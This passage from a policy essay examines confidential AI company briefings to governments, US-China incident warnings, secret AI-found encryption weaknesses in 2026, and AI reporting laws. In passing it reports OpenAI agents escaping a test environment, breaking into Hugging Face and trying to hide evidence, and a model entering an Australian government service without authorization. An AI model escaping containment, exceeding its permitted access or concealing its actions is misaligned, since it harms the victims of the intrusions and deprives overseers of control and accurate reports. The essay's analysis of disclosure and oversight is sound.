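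China would have had reasons to want the warning. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered the files could affect their users. Chinese network operators might also have noticed hundreds of coordinated agents and taken them for an American government operation.

If Washington had sent a message saying that the agents belonged to OpenAI, that nobody had ordered the attack and that the company was shutting them down, Beijing could not have verified the claim about orders without seeing OpenAI's internal records. The company would have been unlikely to hand those over. Members of the Track 2 group that met in Thailand had found the same difficulty in their exercises.

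Other parts of the message would have been easier to check. If it included the internet addresses and tools the agents were using, Chinese defenders could have searched for them on their own networks. They could also have checked whether the activity stopped when Washington said it would. Stopping the attack on schedule would not have proved that it was an accident, but it would have given China less reason to retaliate.

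| Step | Could Beijing check it? | Could the public or a third country? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents leave OpenAI's test environment | No, the logs belong to OpenAI | No |
| They break into Hugging Face | Only from Hugging Face's evidence | Only from Hugging Face's evidence |
| US officials learn of it and decide whether to warn China | No | No, and without a published threshold they could not judge the decision |
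| Washington sends a warning | Yes | Only if a government discloses it |
| Chinese defenders search their networks | Yes, but Washington could not | No |
| The agents stop | Partly, on networks it can monitor | Partly, if victims report it |
| OpenAI fixes the cause | No | Only if outside auditors examine the fix |

Beijing could verify the warning and some of its contents, but it would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the beginning and end of the incident. An independent investigator with access to the company's logs could verify part of that account. China might not trust an American investigator, and OpenAI and the US government would probably refuse a Chinese one. The confidential international inspector in the earlier example would suit this case, if one existed.

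Third countries would have even less information with which to check confidential commitments. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model undergoing an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records linked to individual patients. Australian officials could compare that statement with their own logs, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have required anyone to tell them about the intrusion. Neither government's published text mentions other countries.

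The two governments could borrow a partial remedy from New START by publishing the number of warnings sent and received each year, without details. If Washington reported sending five and Beijing reported receiving three, it would be clear that something had gone wrong. The totals would not reveal software flaws, though in a year with few warnings they might draw attention to a particular incident. People could also compare the totals with reports from victims. If both governments reported no warnings for the year, and Hugging Face or an Australian agency had just described a break-in by an American model, journalists and legislators would know to ask why no warning had been sent.

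## Do private company briefings inform oversight or replace it?

Officials can warn another country about an AI system only if they know what the system has done, and they usually have to learn that from its developer. AI companies test models for weeks or months before release, keep the logs, and employ many of the people who can interpret them. An American official negotiating with China therefore knows what the companies choose to report, plus whatever intelligence agencies and government testers find. This gives companies considerable influence over which dangers governments take seriously.

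### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

Encryption makes bank transfers and medical records unreadable to outsiders. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies and the US government had been privately discussing rapid progress on such problems since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

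The NSA then asked for a pause in cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the *New York Times* account, in which the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, reports that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's almost at a standstill since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

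The public learned about the discoveries in a confusing order. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new "post-quantum" encryption methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that two days later the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. The agency cited private disclosures by AI companies but did not explain that these were unrelated to Anthropic's paper.

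*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how, without public information, people online made dire speculations, including claims that the most widely used cryptographic methods were already broken. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday a US official was telling reporters that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

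That day, 5 December, the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

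The companies did not mention the pause or their reported belief that more computing power might take them much further. Everything in the statement may be true, but a bank deciding how urgently to replace its systems would have wanted to know about that belief.

### What allies and users learned

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms. When asked why the details were secret, he referred the question to the NSA. The prime minister's office also endorsed the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances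 pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

There is no comparable public account of what Washington told India, Brazil or most European governments, though banks in those countries use much of the same encryption. There is also no sign that it told China. The US-China incident channel might not cover a discovery that has harmed nobody, and American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

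People who run the affected systems received advice without an explanation. The advice is still useful, because organizations can adopt post-quantum encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with what they use now. But a hospital that cannot replace everything at once does not know what to replace first. The published timetables are little help. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their migration up to the first half of 2027, while the British agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The difference may be reasonable, since the companies are obvious targets and have plenty of engineers, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the finding.

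Outsiders could judge an earlier disclosure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. A small speedup, like the AES result, is harder to check. Even when a computer has verified the proof, experts must confirm that it addresses the right question. For the secret findings, the public can rely only on what the companies and officials in two governments say.

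### Does slowing the research help?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, welcomes careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that encryption is trusted because it has withstood decades of open attack and review. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on her authority.

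By citing her approvingly in their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI argued against a pause without acknowledging that they were doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more accommodating on a podcast released the next day. He said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and "who sees what when".

The best argument for a pause is that rivals can steal a result much faster than they can discover it, so the NSA's request makes more sense if the main danger is theft rather than independent discovery. Geo News reports estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If an American company found a weakness at the beginning of September, a Chinese laboratory 90 days behind could find it in early December. The American companies may not finish their own migration until the end of June 2027, nearly seven months later. This comparison is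 rough, because the 90-day figure concerns general ability and nobody has published the discovery dates, but it suggests that secrecy can protect users for part of the migration at most.

The NSA faced this choice in the early 1970s, when IBM was designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it and published it around 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith then confirmed that his team had known about the method since 1974.

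American users had benefited from the secret without knowing it. But the Japanese company NTT had introduced a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and the newly published method broke it easily. The secrecy lasted about 16 years, far longer than anyone could expect when several AI companies are searching for the same kinds of weakness.

### Mythos and the US-China talks

The briefings on Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 reached more people, in a fairly clear order. Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive hacking abilities with US officials. The first companies with access included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic extended access to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Everyone else learned of the model from the announcement.

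That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger, Bloomberg reported. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published results within about a week. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

Five weeks after meeting the bankers, Bessent cited Mythos in Beijing as a reason for the planned US-China talks on AI. Company briefings had evidently helped put the subject on the agenda, but they also left the two delegations with unequal knowledge. American officials could question Anthropic and have government testers examine the model, while Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese negotiator who heard that Mythos was dangerous might reasonably have wondered whether the claim was meant to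 promote the model.

The British results made the American claim easier to believe because a government body with no product to sell had tested the model and described what it did. Reporting that Mythos could complete an attack did not reveal the software flaws it had found. In June, Western intelligence agencies went further and publicly warned that the AI cyber threat was "months, not years" away (Euronews, *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn*, 2026).

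### Four ways to brief a government

Several companies voluntarily let government institutes test models before release. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. That autumn the US institute and its British counterpart jointly published evaluations of one model from each company. The institutes chose to publish these evaluations, and they do not publish every result.

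The word "voluntary" may also understate the government's power. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He still approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". The government may have been right to stop those models, but it has not told the public which ones they were or what was wrong with them.

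Classified or informal briefings are probably the fastest way for a company to tell an agency about a problem, since it can call the day it discovers one. Anthropic and OpenAI say they did roughly this. Lying to federal officials is a crime even in a voluntary meeting, but saying nothing usually is not, unless the company has a legal duty to disclose.

**Required confidential reports.** California, New York and the European Union have all written such duties into their rules on advanced AI.

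AI executives had lunch with G7 leaders at the Évian summit in June 2026. A lunch can convey urgency, but it is a poor way to learn what a company would rather not disclose, because presidents and prime ministers have little time and seldom have the technical knowledge to question an answer.

President Trump's meeting with technology executives on 29 September at least had a published result, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan for independent audits and strong internal controls within a system of self-regulation. The public's only recourse if the companies break these promises is to complain.

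### Rules with penalties

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on companies whether or not they sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

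| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public gets | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | A safety framework and an annual report from the regulator | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to address the risks |
| Officials alone get | Incident reports, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework, full model reports and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
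| Who may see the confidential part | The state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, who may share incident reports with the governor, legislators, other state agencies and the federal government | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and outside experts it appoints |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

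For a developer with annual sales of $30 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $900 million, or 900 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The smaller American fines would barely affect such a company's budget, but they may still matter because a company that hid an incident would also suffer embarrassment.

California law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from companies. Starting in 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary with identifying details removed. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Officials can therefore sometimes compare a company's report with one from a victim or an employee.

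None of these rules would clearly have required Anthropic and OpenAI to report the encryption weaknesses. A mathematical discovery does not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly concerns injury, stolen models and loss of control. It also does not clearly belong in the regular summaries, because the law defines a catastrophic cyber risk as a model carrying out an attack without meaningful human oversight. New York's definition is similar. The European duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, and these models were unreleased. The companies therefore used the private briefings to give officials important information that the law did not clearly require them to report.

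OpenAI's escaped agents, which hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, fit the reporting rules better, but the Californian rule would clearly apply only if the agents had injured someone or had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Investigators reported that the agents tried to hide evidence. The EU code is simpler to apply because it lists cyberattacks involving a model among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days. OpenAI could still argue that the code did not cover a research model it had never sold.

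### When the government demands documents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can compel companies to provide information rather than rely on what they volunteer. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

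A company chooses the subject of a briefing and usually writes the slides, but in an investigation the FTC chooses the questions and can ask a court to enforce its demands. Its investigators can also compare the company's public claims about safety with the emails its staff wrote at the time. An omission that would go unnoticed in a briefing might then become evidence of deception.

This information also stays largely confidential, because documents a company hands over under such a demand are exempt from public records requests, although congressional committees can obtain them. The FTC is also poorly placed to judge a new attack on encryption, and its authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, not national security. A government could also use its compulsory powers to punish a company that criticized it. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change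 how it designs its models. Companies may also say less in voluntary briefings if they expect a subpoena to follow.

### What confidentiality buys

Software companies have long kept newly discovered flaws secret while engineers repair them, often for about 90 days. Flaws in encryption make the case for confidentiality stronger and the deadline harder to set. A company can fix a programming mistake with an update, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, every organization that uses the method has to replace it.

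Confidentiality also protects dangerous details, though less well than officials might hope. Once the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in systems "currently in use", every capable laboratory knew there was something to find, and mathematicians search harder when they know a solution exists. The government may have slowed that search a little by withholding the names of the algorithms, but a determined rival can try the handful that matter most.

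The strongest evidence that confidentiality encourages early reporting comes from aviation. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own near misses, but many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. The following year NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. It has received more than two million reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

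AI companies have a similar reason to prefer a private report. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Executives in that position might well delay a report that would appear in the next day's newspapers. The encryption case fits this argument, since the companies told the government months before the public heard. But aviation shows only that confidentiality helps when the organization receiving the reports is independent and publishes what it learns.

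### What companies leave out

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company's experts. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. As a result, the FAA left the system out of its training requirements, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had access to Boeing throughout, but it relied on those two pilots for information about the system.

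A company can mislead officials without lying by reporting only good news. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why this should be difficult if everyone knows the company has a result. A company with a good result will publish it to distinguish itself from companies with worse results, so silence soon looks like bad news. The argument fails when officials do not know whether a test took place.

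Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a company has tested whether its model can attack power grids, and that half of such tests have alarming results. If the company reports only reassuring results, officials will hear nothing 75 percent of the time. When they hear nothing, there is a one in three chance that the company is hiding an alarming result. If the law requires the company to disclose which tests it ran, silence about the result of a completed test becomes a clear warning. A list of tests would reveal very little that could help an attacker, so officials could publish most of it.

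Companies can also exaggerate, since a model that frightens the Treasury secretary will look powerful to investors. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI exaggerated the encryption findings. The British agency called the findings valid, but it had received them from another government.

Capture, in which officials come to see a problem as the industry does, is harder to detect. The same companies that brief the government help to shape its rules. In August the White House asked AI companies to review its new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). On 5 December it promoted the companies' joint statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the administration's task force on AI. Officials and companies had good reason to coordinate after a week of panic.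 But Clayton was working with the companies and had helped decide what they would disclose, so his statement was not an independent check on their assurances.

The NSA's request shows that agencies can also influence companies. Three companies paused valuable research at the agency's request, apparently without a published order that anyone could challenge in court. Geo News reports that the NSA was considering further measures, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant findings. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

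A first look would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American banks may also help it read foreign messages. Its behavior in December was reassuring, because it told operators of sensitive American systems to change their encryption, and its targets can use the same post-quantum standards. But new encryption does not protect messages already intercepted and stored, so a secret weakness would keep some of its value to eavesdroppers.

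Since 2021, China has had a similar rule, which requires companies to report software flaws to its industry ministry within two days. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after one of the business's engineers reported a serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j to the program's developers first. If Washington also claims first access to its companies' discoveries, officials on both sides will come to AI talks knowing about flaws they cannot discuss. Each side will also have reason to suspect the other of keeping some for its own hackers.

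### Who gains from hearing first

Early knowledge benefits even people who mean no harm. Companies with access to Mythos could start repairing their products before competitors knew which kinds of flaws it was finding. Eight large technology companies publicly supported the NSA's December warning, so they must have known about it at least shortly beforehand. Anyone who knew of the warning in November could have bought cybersecurity shares or sold bitcoin. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the opportunity is a good reason to record who knew what and when.

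Companies do not necessarily tell their own government first. In 2017 researchers told Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, two serious weaknesses in computer processors. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Intel had warned some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. American cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws from the news in January 2018. Large customers needed time to prepare fixes, but telling Chinese companies first worried officials who suspected those companies would inform Beijing.

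The proposed NSA rules could cause the opposite problem. Geo News reports that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or reserve important research for Americans. That would favor companies with large American research teams and leave fewer people able to find mistakes.

### Better oversight of private briefings

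Legislators with security clearances could hear what the public cannot, but clearance alone achieves little. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a secret briefing on an NSA surveillance program. He then sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not properly evaluate the program without consulting his staff. He kept a copy in a safe because he had no other way to register his concern. A committee overseeing AI briefings would need its own cryptographers and machine-learning experts with the same clearance. It would also need the right to question companies without agency officials present.

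Independent review is closer to happening. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for standards on controlling their models and for reviews by their boards. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

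A company that hires its own auditors can also replace them. Auditing would be much stronger if someone other than the company assigned the auditors, and if they could report serious disagreements directly to a regulator or the board. They should also see the log of what the company told each government, so they can tell whether it gave Washington, London and Brussels different accounts of the same model.

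Timed release would deal with the encryption findings most directly. The companies and the NSA could promise to name the affected algorithms on a fixed date, or earlier if someone else published them. An obvious date is the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own migration. Some hospitals and small banks would still be using the old encryption, so the government might release only the names then and delay the technical details. An independent panel should have to approve any further delay, since the agency asking for more time may also be exploiting the weakness.

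The companies could immediately publish a digital fingerprint of each secret paper, which would let outsiders later confirm that nobody had rewritten it. When the papers came out, cryptographers could judge whether the danger was as remote as the companies said on 5 December, and whether the hospitals that received only general advice should have been told more.
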